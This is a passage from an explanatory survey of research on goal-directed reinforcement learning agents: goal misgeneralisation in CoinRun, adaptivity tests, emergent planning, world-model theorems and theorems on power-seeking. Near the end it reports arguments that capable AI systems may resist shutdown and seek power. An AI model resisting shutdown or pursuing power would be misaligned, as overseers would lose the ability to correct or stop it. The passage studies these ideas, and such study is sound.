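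In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. They were still pursuing keys as they had when keys were scarce, rather than mistaking one object for another.

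Langosco and colleagues also tested two of the rival explanations in CoinRun. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic therefore assigned high value to being at the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

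This result shows that looking for an agent's internal objective in its critic can be misleading. The critic estimates how good a situation is, but the actor does not use that estimate when choosing an action. An observer who assumed that the agent's goal was the place the critic rated highest would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

The experiment also does not show that "move right" is an internal objective. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, and say that their work does not demonstrate a learned search process. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, that it is pursuing some reward or that it is a simple device reacting to what is in front of it. They calculated this comparison only for paths they had constructed in a small grid world. The calculation correctly classified a path to the goal's old location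 as goal-directed, and mostly random wandering as the work of a device. It quickly becomes impractical for large environments. The CoinRun agent may have had a representation of the end of the level, or only a set of reactions that moved it right and made it jump when necessary.

### A local change in reward

The CoinRun agent had stopped learning before the coin moved. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an agent does better if it keeps learning and has a model of its environment. The test, called local change adaptation (LoCA), is a close analogue of outcome devaluation.

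In the simplest version, an agent moves on a grid of 25 by 4 cells with an exit at each end. Exit T1 gives 4 points, exit T2 gives 2, and the discount is 0.97. From a cell *d*₁ steps from T1 and *d*₂ steps from T2, the agent should head for T1 if

4 × 0.97^*d*₁ > 2 × 0.97^*d*₂

which holds unless T1 is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. T1 is therefore the better choice almost everywhere. After the agent has learned this, the experimenters reduce T1's reward to 1. The agent should now head for T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps farther away. Changing one number has reversed the best direction across almost the whole grid.

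In this phase, the agent always starts in a small zone around T1, which it can leave only by ending the episode. It can discover that T1 now gives 1 point, but it cannot revisit the rest of the grid. Like the rat that learns about the pellets away from the lever, it must apply what it learned in one situation to others.

To score an agent, van Seijen and colleagues then let it train on the whole grid and tested at intervals whether it reached T2 from the middle. The score, called the LoCA regret, is the number of training steps weighted by the share of tests that the agent fails. An agent that learned a table of moves and rewards, and recalculated the value of every cell from it, scored zero. It still scored zero when it learned the table at a tenth of the speed, and when irrelevant details multiplied the number of states by five. Two model-free methods, Sarsa(λ) and Q-learning, scored about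 14,900 and 39,500.

Some agents with models also did badly. Regret was about 1,700 when the model predicted one step ahead, about 24,900 when it predicted two, and about 34,800 when it predicted five. The cell an agent will reach in five steps depends on what it does in between, so the predictions of a five-step model learned while the agent was heading for T1 reflect the old policy. When the agents learned the changed task from scratch, however, the one with the five-step model had the lowest regret of the three, so good performance on a single task was a poor guide to adaptability.

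The same work tested MuZero, an agent that learns a model and uses it to search through possible actions, on a version of Mountain Car. In this task, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. At its best setting, MuZero's regret was about 2,200, against 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), a model-free method. MuZero adapted sooner than Sarsa(λ) but more slowly than an ideal planner, which would have adapted immediately.

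### Which model-based agents adapted

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the scoring. An agent passes if it performs nearly optimally from all over the environment in both phases, even though it trains only near T1 in the second.

Three simple model-based agents performed about equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. That agent had a one-step model and updated the value of a randomly chosen cell at each step. The second agent had the same model but updated only the cell it was in, so during the local phase the values of cells it didn't visit never changed. The third failed because its two-step model had the old policy built into it. Both failing agents scored lower than Sarsa(λ), which also failed to adapt. Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collected its one point, while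 the two model-based agents mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Wan and colleagues then tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn models from images with neural networks, on moving the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to one of two targets. Neither agent adapted when the reward changed. Both learn from a store of past experience. When Wan and colleagues left the store alone, records from before the change made the model overestimate the reward at T1. When they emptied it at the change, the model learned the correct reward at T1 but lost what it had learned about rewards elsewhere, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

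Adaptive linear Dyna, an agent without neural networks, avoided this dilemma. It updates its model as it goes, and represents states so that learning about one changes predictions for only a few others. It adapted quickly in Mountain Car, even when chance affected the car's movements. A version with neural networks did not adapt quickly, despite a search over many settings.

Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, later used separate models for different parts of the environment, so that an agent can revise one model without damaging the others. They report that this allowed PlaNet, Dreamer and a neural version of Dyna to adapt effectively.

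| Agent | Learns a model? | Adapted after training near T1 only? |
|---|---|---|
| Table of single steps, all values recalculated | Yes | Yes |
| Table of single steps, random cells updated | Yes | Yes |
| Table of single steps, current cell updated | Yes | No |
| Table of two-step predictions | Yes | No |
| Sarsa(λ) | No | No |
| MuZero | Yes | Only partly |
| PlaNet and DreamerV2 | Yes | No |
| Adaptive linear Dyna | Yes | Yes |
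| Dyna with neural networks | Yes | No |
| PlaNet, Dreamer and neural Dyna with partial models | Yes | Yes |

A model-based agent therefore will not necessarily follow a change in the value of an outcome. Its model must also stay accurate in places it has not visited recently, and its planning must apply the new information to those places. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) emphasises that LoCA measures only this ability, and not others such as exploration. (The Dreamer agent in Balloch's experiment never found the shortcut over safe lava because it had not explored enough.) Failing LoCA is weak evidence about what an agent is aiming at. With an emptied store, DreamerV2 no longer had accurate information about T2, so even a perfect planner using its model could have gone the wrong way.

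### A model-free agent that plans

An agent built without a model of its environment can still learn to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

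The network is a three-layer recurrent type called DRC, which runs its calculations three times before each move. Like the networks that learned to follow swaps of a bandit's arms, it was trained with a model-free method, here over 250 million moves. Researchers already knew that it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. That suggests planning, but a complicated set of habits might also benefit from extra time.

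Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They looked for such plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal activity. One set of probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would step onto it later in the level and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The possible outputs of each probe were the four directions and "never".

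DRC stores 32 numbers for each square in each layer, so a probe that reads one square has only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible answers, and is unlikely to be computing the plan itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on levels from a separate set. They gave the five answers equal weight in the score so that the many "never" squares would not dominate it. The probes far outperformed probes given the board itself, so the network must have already computed much of the answer.

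When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box went to which target. When they made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of calculation, the plans that the probes read predicted its later behaviour more accurately.

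### Changing the plan from outside

A probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans to test whether they guide the agent's actions. Each probe contains a pattern of activity for each of its five answers. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to squares on a short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of a longer route. If the agent uses the plan, it should now take the longer route, which it would normally avoid.

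The experiment used 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotations and reflections increased each set to 200. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. Interventions with random patterns of similar strength served as a comparison.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
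|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the smaller differences are less convincing. In the third layer, however, the probe patterns redirected boxes about 20 times as often as random patterns did. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also changed to fit the longer route.

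Across versions of the network saved during the first 50 million moves of training, extra time before the first move reliably helped the agent only after the probes could read its plans well. Together with the interventions, this is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaced a bad route with a better one.

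### What may have favoured planning

Planning is useful in Sokoban because the agent sees the whole board, nothing is random, and some mistakes are irreversible. A complete table of moves would also be far too large for the network to hold, as it would be in chess. Even on a board without walls, there are about 38 million ways to place four boxes and the player, and about 24 trillion if the targets' positions vary too.

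The architecture fits the puzzle as well. The network's memory has the same layout as the board, and each part of it exchanges information mainly with its neighbours, much as a push affects only nearby squares. Repeated rounds of calculation allow a route to grow step by step. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC network without the extra rounds, in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and in a DRC network playing a small version of Pac-Man, so the exact combination is not essential. They leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. (Proofs that some agents need a world model concern agents that can reach many different goals.)

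The Sokoban agent had to follow its targets because, unlike the coin in CoinRun, they were in different places from level to level. It also formed plans when Bush and colleagues added boxes and targets or made walls appear and disappear during a level. None of these changes altered the reward for putting a box on a target. If the targets had been on the same four squares in every training level, planning to push boxes to those squares would have earned the same reward as planning to push them to targets. Training could then have produced a capable planner that kept pushing boxes to the old squares after someone moved the targets.

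## Agents that can reach many different goals

The Sokoban network shows that training without a model can produce a planner, but another network with the same score might work differently. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as an input and act to reach it. If such an agent can reach many different goals in one environment and is competent enough at those with several steps, an observer can work out from its choices alone how the environment responds to actions.

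### The agent and its goals

The simplest goal in the theorem is a set of states that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also require a particular action. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can offer several sequences, of which the agent need complete only one. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either carry out a long repair, in which each step has to work first time, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair often goes wrong, the robot should look for the engineer. Its choice therefore carries information about which course is more likely to succeed.

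Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The failure rate δ limits its regret. For every goal the theorem covers, and from every starting state, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy reaches a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.2 must reach it at least 48 per cent of the time. The number *n* is the greatest goal depth for which this holds.

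The environment must be fully observable, with finitely many states and rules that don't change. It must also be communicating, which means that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The grid world meets these conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover environments where mistakes can be irreversible, such as a building where a robot can fall down a lift shaft and never get out. The agent must be deterministic, but the theorem assumes nothing about its architecture, its training or the consistency of its preferences.

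In this theorem, a world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities with a known limit on their error. Accurate estimates are enough to simulate the environment under any policy.

### Reading a model from the agent's choices

Suppose wind blows across one cell of the grid, so that a move north from there succeeds with probability *p*. An observer who cannot see the wind gives the agent a goal that can be met in two ways. The agent can go west first and then finish with at most *k* successes in 50 attempts at the move north, or go east first and finish with more than *k*. It returns to the cell after each attempt.

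The agent cannot influence the wind, so it can only commit to the more likely result. As the observer raises *k*, "at most *k*" eventually becomes the better choice. If *p* is 0.5, the chance of at most 24 successes is 44 per cent and the chance of at most 25 is 56 per cent. An optimal agent therefore goes east when *k* is 24 and west when *k* is 25. The observer divides 25 by 50 and correctly estimates *p* as 0.5.

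An imperfect agent may change its choice at the wrong place, but not far from the right one. Whichever result is likelier has a probability of at least one half, so an agent with failure rate δ can commit only to a result whose probability is at least (1 − δ)/2. Suppose it changes from "more than" to "at most" when *k* reaches *j*. Then the chance of *j* or more successes and the chance of *j* or fewer must both be at least (1 − δ)/2. According to Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random number lands at least *t* away from its mean is no more than its variance divided by *t*². The number of successes has mean 50*p* and variance 50*p*(1 − *p*), so *j* can differ from 50*p* by at most √(100*p*(1 − *p*)/(1 − δ)). Dividing by 50 gives the limit on the error. With *n* − 1 attempts instead of 50, this is the bound in the theorem:

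| *P̂* − *P* | ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

*P* is the true probability of the transition and *P̂* is the observer's estimate. For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.2, the right-hand side is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11, so the estimate must lie between 0.39 and 0.61.

| Goal depth *n* | Failure rate δ | True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
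| 5,001 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| 51 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 401 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 51 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.022 |

Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible policy on goals of depth 401 reveals as much as a far more reliable agent tested at depth 51. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can be competent and still treat an event that happens once in a hundred attempts as if it never happens.

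The bound is often loose because Chebyshev's inequality doesn't use the shape of the distribution. With *p* = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ = 0.2, exact calculation shows that the agent must change its choice at 25, as an optimal agent would. With δ = 0.5, the agent can be off by at most two successes, an error of 0.04, while the bound allows 0.14.

The proof requires the agent to reach only about *n* of these either-or goals for each transition, rather than every goal of depth *n*. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain why training on a limited set of tasks sometimes produces abilities nobody trained for, because doing a few simple tasks well may already require knowing enough about the environment to plan for any other task.

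### Immediate goals and uneven competence

The bound gives no information at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that a better proof would not change this. They construct an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach at the next step, whatever value a given transition probability takes, so its choices reveal nothing about that probability. An agent with immediate goals needs at most to know which action is most likely to succeed. If moving north is the best way to reach a cell, the agent moves north whether that works 60 or 90 per cent of the time. The exact probability starts to matter when the agent must compare long courses of action.

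The theorem demands a high standard of competence, because a single goal at which the agent always fails makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested agents that fall short of this standard in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on records of random behaviour there, using longer records to make agents more capable. Every agent completely failed at some goals at every depth tested, but a simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The researchers measured each agent's ability by *n*, the greatest depth at which its average regret was no more than 0.04. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so agents that could handle goals four times as deep gave estimates with about half the error.

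This is encouraging for the method, but an environment with 2,000 transition probabilities is tiny. The method would be hard to apply to a household robot, because an observer would first have to list the possible states of the house.

### A model in the policy is not yet a planner

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The observer could extract the wind's strength just as well from a lookup table that lists the right move for every goal and every stage of progress towards it, though such a table would usually be too large to store.

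Evidence of use has to come from inside the agent, as when Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban network's route by altering its plans. Probing and the extraction method complement each other. Probes need access to a network's activity, and researchers must train new ones for each network. The extraction method needs only the agent's choices and works for any agent that meets the standard, but it can miss knowledge that the agent has but uses badly.

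The result is still much stronger than the good regulator theorem, which counts even a regulator that always does the same thing as a model. An agent that always moved west would fail badly at half of the either-or goals. The difference comes from the variety of goals. The grid's optimal table for collecting points at A has only one direction per cell, and many different winds could leave those directions unchanged. But if the agent must reach thousands of goals, there are few environments in which all its choices would be good.

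However, the observer supplies the goal. The observer can ask for at most 20 successes in one trial and more than 30 in the next, and the theorem requires the agent to pursue either equally well. The observer infers the environment from the agent's policy and the goals, whereas inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and an environment. The proof does not imply that the agent would prefer any outcome if nobody supplied a goal, or that it would keep one goal after receiving another.

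### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Two later papers relax the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) lets the agent choose at random but requires δ to be below one half. Without this limit, an agent could toss a coin at the start of every either-or goal to decide which option to commit to, then carry out the attempts. It would succeed half the time, which is always at least half the best achievable rate, but its choices would reveal nothing about the wind. Below the limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, although the bound is looser.

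Cifuentes also counts depth differently, treating each attempt as two sub-goals. The first is to reach the cell and make the move, and the second is to get a particular result. Fifty attempts therefore need goals of depth 101 on this count, not 51.

The original either-or goals have many alternatives, because each order in which the successes could occur is a separate sequence. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as one success in a single attempt or a run of failures. Suppose the move north works a quarter of the time. An optimal agent asked for either one success or four failures in a row chooses the failures, which have a 32 per cent chance. Five failures in a row have only a 24 per cent chance, so the agent then chooses the success. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the move's success probability *p* lies between 0.245 and 0.276. For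 deterministic agents with δ below one half, the error of this method shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than 1/√*n*.

The same paper extends the theorem to agents that do not see the full state. The extension implies that even an agent that sees nothing must know the transition probabilities. Its goals still concern the true states and have no time limit, so after its first move it can wander at random until it has made all the attempts by accident. It needs knowledge only for the first move, when it commits to the likelier result, and it may then succeed without ever finding out. Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and notes that the result no longer holds if the goals concern only what the agent observes. A penalty for taking too long might also invalidate the result.

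### Bets on what the agent will observe

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) avoids this problem by stating the tasks in terms of observations. Each test consists of a series of actions and a set of possible observations. The agent bets on whether taking the actions will produce one of those observations, and it succeeds if its bet is right. The results concern average regret over a specified distribution of bets, so an agent may fail some bets completely.

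Suppose the event has a probability of 0.8. An agent that bets against it a tenth of the time is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so its regret is 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075. An agent with no more regret than this must bet on the event at least nine times in ten. If the event's probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of only about 0.04. Low regret therefore requires an agent to predict correctly only when one outcome is clearly more likely than the other.

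Such bets show which outcome the agent treats as more likely, but not by how much, because the agent should bet the same way whether an event's probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi estimates the probability the agent assigns by offering it a choice between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a lottery with a 0.65 chance, but not to one with a 0.75 chance, it is treating the event's probability as about 0.7. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the typical error in these estimates is at most 0.15.

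When the agent sees the full state, Nayebi also proves a version of the original theorem for average regret. In the worst-case theorem, the error becomes arbitrarily small for deep enough goals at any failure rate below 1. In the average-case version, part of the error bound depends on the average regret and does not shrink as goals get deeper, because an agent may know most of the environment very well and some of it not at all.

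### Memory that tracks the regime

Changing environments matter to these results because acting well in them can require memory. In the grid without the lamp, the ten points are at A or at B, and the agent cannot see which. Suppose the chance of finding them at A is 90 per cent if the agent last collected them there, and 10 per cent if it last collected them at B. The agent is in the same cell in both cases and must bet on whether the points are at A.

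An agent that remembers nothing must bet the same way after both histories. If it bets on A, its regret is zero after the first history and 1 − 0.1/0.9, or 0.89, after the other, for an average of 0.44. Betting on B or choosing at random gives the same average. So any agent with an average regret below 0.44 over these two histories must be in a different memory state after each.

Nayebi proves this for arbitrary memories and derives a corollary about hidden regimes. If tasks come from a mixture of regimes that call for opposite bets with a clear margin, the agent's memory must distinguish the regimes in all but a limited share of the tested cases. With probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and an average regret of 0.05, that share is at most 11 per cent, and it approaches zero as regret does.

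The corollary generalises the switching bandit example. It applies only to regimes that reverse a bet the agent has to make, so the agent can still ignore changes that leave all its best bets the same.

Nayebi compares regime-tracking memory to emotion because a lasting internal state can influence behaviour across many tasks, as a mood does. Nayebi specifies that the comparison is about function, not feeling. The mathematics supports a weaker claim than the comparison suggests. It requires only that an agent's memory differ after two histories that call for opposite bets, and a single stored digit can meet that requirement.

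Another corollary is that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and store only the distinctions those bets require, each one's memory can be translated into the other's. The bandit networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied probably stored more than those distinctions, which would explain why the translation was less accurate in one direction.

### Why shifts in the environment require causal knowledge

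Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, which represents what influences what. Richens and colleagues compare this theorem with the one about reaching many goals and conclude that adapting to such changes requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar environment.

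The argument concerns two parts of the state that change at the same time. Imagine a room with two lamps, X and Y, and a button that usually lights both. In one possible wiring, the button lights X, and a sensor next to X switches on Y. In the other, the button lights Y, and a sensor next to Y switches on X. If the sensors work instantly, each action leads to each next state with the same probability under both wirings. An agent that knows these probabilities can plan for any goal involving the lamps without knowing which wiring is real.

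Suppose someone removes the bulb from X. Under the first wiring, the button no longer lights Y, so an agent that wants Y lit should walk across the room to a manual switch. Under the second, the button still works. Two agents with the same accurate transition model could disagree about whether the button still lights Y, and only the one with the right causal model would act well immediately after the change. An agent with time to experiment could press the button and see, so the requirement applies to agents that must do well without experimenting first.

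The transition model contains some causal knowledge, since it describes what follows if the agent takes a given action. Nayebi shows that this knowledge can be recovered from good performance on the bets, provided that the transition probabilities describe the real effects of choosing an action. Counterfactuals cannot generally be recovered this way. If the agent moved north and the wind blew it back, the model gives the chance that a move east would succeed, but not whether the agent would have met the same gust had it moved east at that moment.

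### When the rules keep drifting

The theorems that recover transition probabilities assume these stay fixed. Nayebi's results under partial observability can cover changes in the rules if a finite hidden state describes them, as it does when the points move between A and B. The bets can then be about which rules hold when the agent makes them. None of these theorems establishes what a competent agent must contain if the transition probabilities keep drifting to values they have never had before.

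The extraction method becomes ambiguous in that case. Suppose the chance that a move north succeeds rises steadily from 0.3 on the first attempt to 0.7 on the fiftieth. The most likely number of successes is still 25, so an optimal agent switches its choice at the same point as if the chance were always 0.5. The observer would infer a constant wind that matches hardly any of the attempts. Goals about only the first ten or last ten attempts could reveal this drift, but if the drift continued without limit, the observer would have to keep adding new goals.

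It is also unclear whether an agent could become as competent as the theorems assume. If the drift follows a pattern, an agent might have to track that pattern, much as the integral controller tracks a disturbance. If the drift has no pattern, past experience does not help predict it and even the best policy may do badly, so an agent could have low regret while knowing little. Richens and colleagues conclude that when learning a model in advance is infeasible, an agent must keep learning as it acts, and its interaction with the environment limits how fast it can learn. That is a reasonable expectation about capable agents, but no theorem yet establishes a corresponding requirement on their memory or learning method.

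### Whether success at long tasks brings wanting

A goal-conditioned agent pursues whatever goal it is given as input. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that AI systems able to complete long tasks will have wants, in the behavioural sense of bringing about an outcome despite obstacles. Long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, keep running into unexpected problems. To finish one, a system must notice what has gone wrong, find a way round it and return to its target, rather than switch to a new target at each obstacle. Soares considers the connection almost tautological, though he calls his own statement of it vague.

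Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the outcome a system pursues need not be the one its designers trained it on or asked for. Humans, for example, ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and their invention of birth control showed that they had never been aiming at genetic fitness. He expects an AI system that resembles humans in this respect to treat an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle. CoinRun is a small example of an agent staying competent while no longer pursuing the intended goal.

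Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a system can be good at finding the action that maximises some outcome X without wanting X. If it does equally well when asked about a different outcome, Y, it has a general skill at predicting the results of actions, and its user chooses which outcome to apply that skill to. Christiano accepted that one can define "wanting" so that a language model wants whatever its prompt asks for. But people can control such wants by changing the prompt, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on wants that people cannot control or test. He thought Soares's argument was persuasive largely because it switched between these two meanings.

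The agent in the world-model theorem is a precise example of what Christiano describes. It must be good at X, at Y and at every other goal up to a certain depth, but this skill doesn't imply that it prefers any of them. Christiano still expected a system that gets high reward in many different contexts to be particularly likely to have wants of the more worrying kind, for reward or something that goes along with it. He attributed this to general competence, not to long tasks in particular.

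One of several answers from defenders of Soares draws on his earlier comment about how large the world is. Nobody can write a complete plan for a programme of biological experiments in advance, because each result changes what to do next and the full tree of possibilities is too big to store. Even a chess program cannot list its moves before the game. An adviser that only answers questions must therefore either propose a plan that includes a reasoner working in real time, or receive fresh observations and recommend one action at a time. Either way, something keeps steering towards the goal throughout the task.

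But the user can also ask again after every surprise, and it is not obvious that the adviser is then aiming at the final outcome rather than just at giving a good answer each time. Suppose designers train a system for a six-month project by having a person review each hour of its work and rate how promising the actions look. The system might aim only at the reviewer's approval for that hour. This could make it less effective than a system trained on the final result, though the participants in the exchange did not agree on how much less.

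Others attributed the wanting to the whole system. Software that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result will pursue a target through obstacles, even if the model would help just as readily with the opposite target. On this view, whether people can read and control the system's goal is a separate question. Both sides agreed that people can still choose the target when it comes from a human-written prompt, and that this may stop being true if most of a system's ability comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks.

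Another, more practical answer was that even if an adviser without goals could handle long tasks, people would soon connect it to tools and give it goals, because a system that does the work is more useful than one that explains how to do it. This is a prediction about users, so it doesn't refute Christiano's point about the adviser.

Whether the theorem's agent has wants in Soares's sense depends on whether the goal counts as part of the agent. If it does, an agent told to reach A wants to reach A, because it gets there from every cell and despite the wind. If the goal is instead part of the agent's circumstances, the agent wants nothing in particular, because the outcome it brings about changes with the goal it is given. Under either description, succeeding at long tasks requires steering towards the current goal. To argue that the agent would also resist a change of goal, one needs a reason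 to think the goal would become fixed inside it, and success at the task is not such a reason. The theorem cannot show whether training tends to fix the goal, because it takes the agent's ability as given, regardless of how the agent acquired it.

A later reviewer of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but denied that disaster follows. An AI system that wants to finish its task might also want to act with integrity, and integrity could prevail when the two conflict. Its designers might shape its desire to finish the task so that turning against them never looks attractive, or people might decide not to build systems that pursue long tasks on their own. The reviewer offered these as possibilities in principle and acknowledged practical difficulties with each.

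The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist questions an assumption behind many arguments about AI risk, that a capable AI has one fixed top-level goal which directs all its other abilities and which its own thinking never revises. Humans do not seem to work like this. They can reconsider even their deepest aims, using the same reasoning they use to pursue them. Someone may stick to a ten-year project through every setback and then decide that it was not worth doing. If an AI system were similar, its persistence within a task would be poor evidence about what it would pursue afterwards. Its aims might become better or worse on reflection, but an observer could not predict them by finding one goal and assuming that it stays fixed.

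## Optimal policies that keep options open

An observer may be able to predict part of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Money, information and staying switched on help with many goals, so agents with very different goals may all try to secure them. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea mainly to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and notes that most of the proposed examples are forms of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned it into a theorem about Markov decision processes.

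### One room or three

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single room that it can never leave. The right path leads to a hall with doors to three other rooms, and the agent must choose one and stay there for good. Only the rooms give reward, each a fixed amount at every step. The four amounts are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, and the agent follows the best policy for them.

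If the discount γ is very close to 1, the delay in the hall hardly matters, so the best policy is to go to whichever room gives the most reward. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be that room, so the right-hand path is optimal for three-quarters of reward functions.

The result does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be placed in the rooms in 24 ways. The largest is in the left-hand room in six of these and in one of the right-hand rooms in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count reward functions in this way. They prove that, under certain conditions, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the branch with more long-run options as favour the other.

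"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state as the average reward per step that an optimal agent could earn from there onwards, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the left-hand room has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. An action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

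In some environments, seeking power in this sense is suboptimal for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north keeps three lasting states within reach, while going north-east keeps only two of them. North leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the longer route to the two shared states. North-east is therefore optimal whenever one of those two has the highest reward, which is the case for two-thirds of reward functions.

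As in the grid world, a lookup table can implement the policy, so the agent needs no concept of power. For given rewards, an optimal agent must take the branch with the best room. The theorem is about how often that branch is the larger one.

### What the theorem requires

The environment must have finitely many states, the agent must see them fully, and its policy must be optimal. The larger branch must also contain a copy of the smaller one. In the example, swapping the labels of the left-hand room and one right-hand room turns every long-run option on the left into one on the right. The two branches must also not share their lasting states.

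How often a path is optimal depends on how many lasting outcomes it lets the agent choose between, not on how many states there are. If every door in the hall led at random to one of the three rooms, the agent would have only one option on the right, worth the average of the three rewards. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the right-hand path would then be optimal only half the time. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their symmetry condition hard to meet.

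The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose the left-hand room has a lamp that the agent can leave red, green or off, and the reward may depend on its colour. The left-hand path then also leads to three lasting states, so its share rises from a quarter to a half. Whether the colour should count depends on which goals are plausible, which the theorem does not determine.

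The main theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a discount of 1. With a lower discount γ, the delay in the hall matters. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the right-hand path is optimal for a share 0.75γ of reward functions, which is 74 per cent at γ = 0.99 but 37.5 per cent at γ = 0.5. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for every discount, but it requires a much stricter symmetry that covers the whole route and its timing.

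"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies its theorem to shutdown by modelling shutdown as a state that the agent can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost ends on a "game over" screen, whereas a player that survives can still reach thousands of lasting states. Most reward functions defined on the game's states therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the usual score. The same reasoning implies that a robot usually won't idle forever in one particular spot, though it may well pass through that spot.

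### Decision-makers that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure that makes a choice based on a setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can change its choice from the first set to the second.

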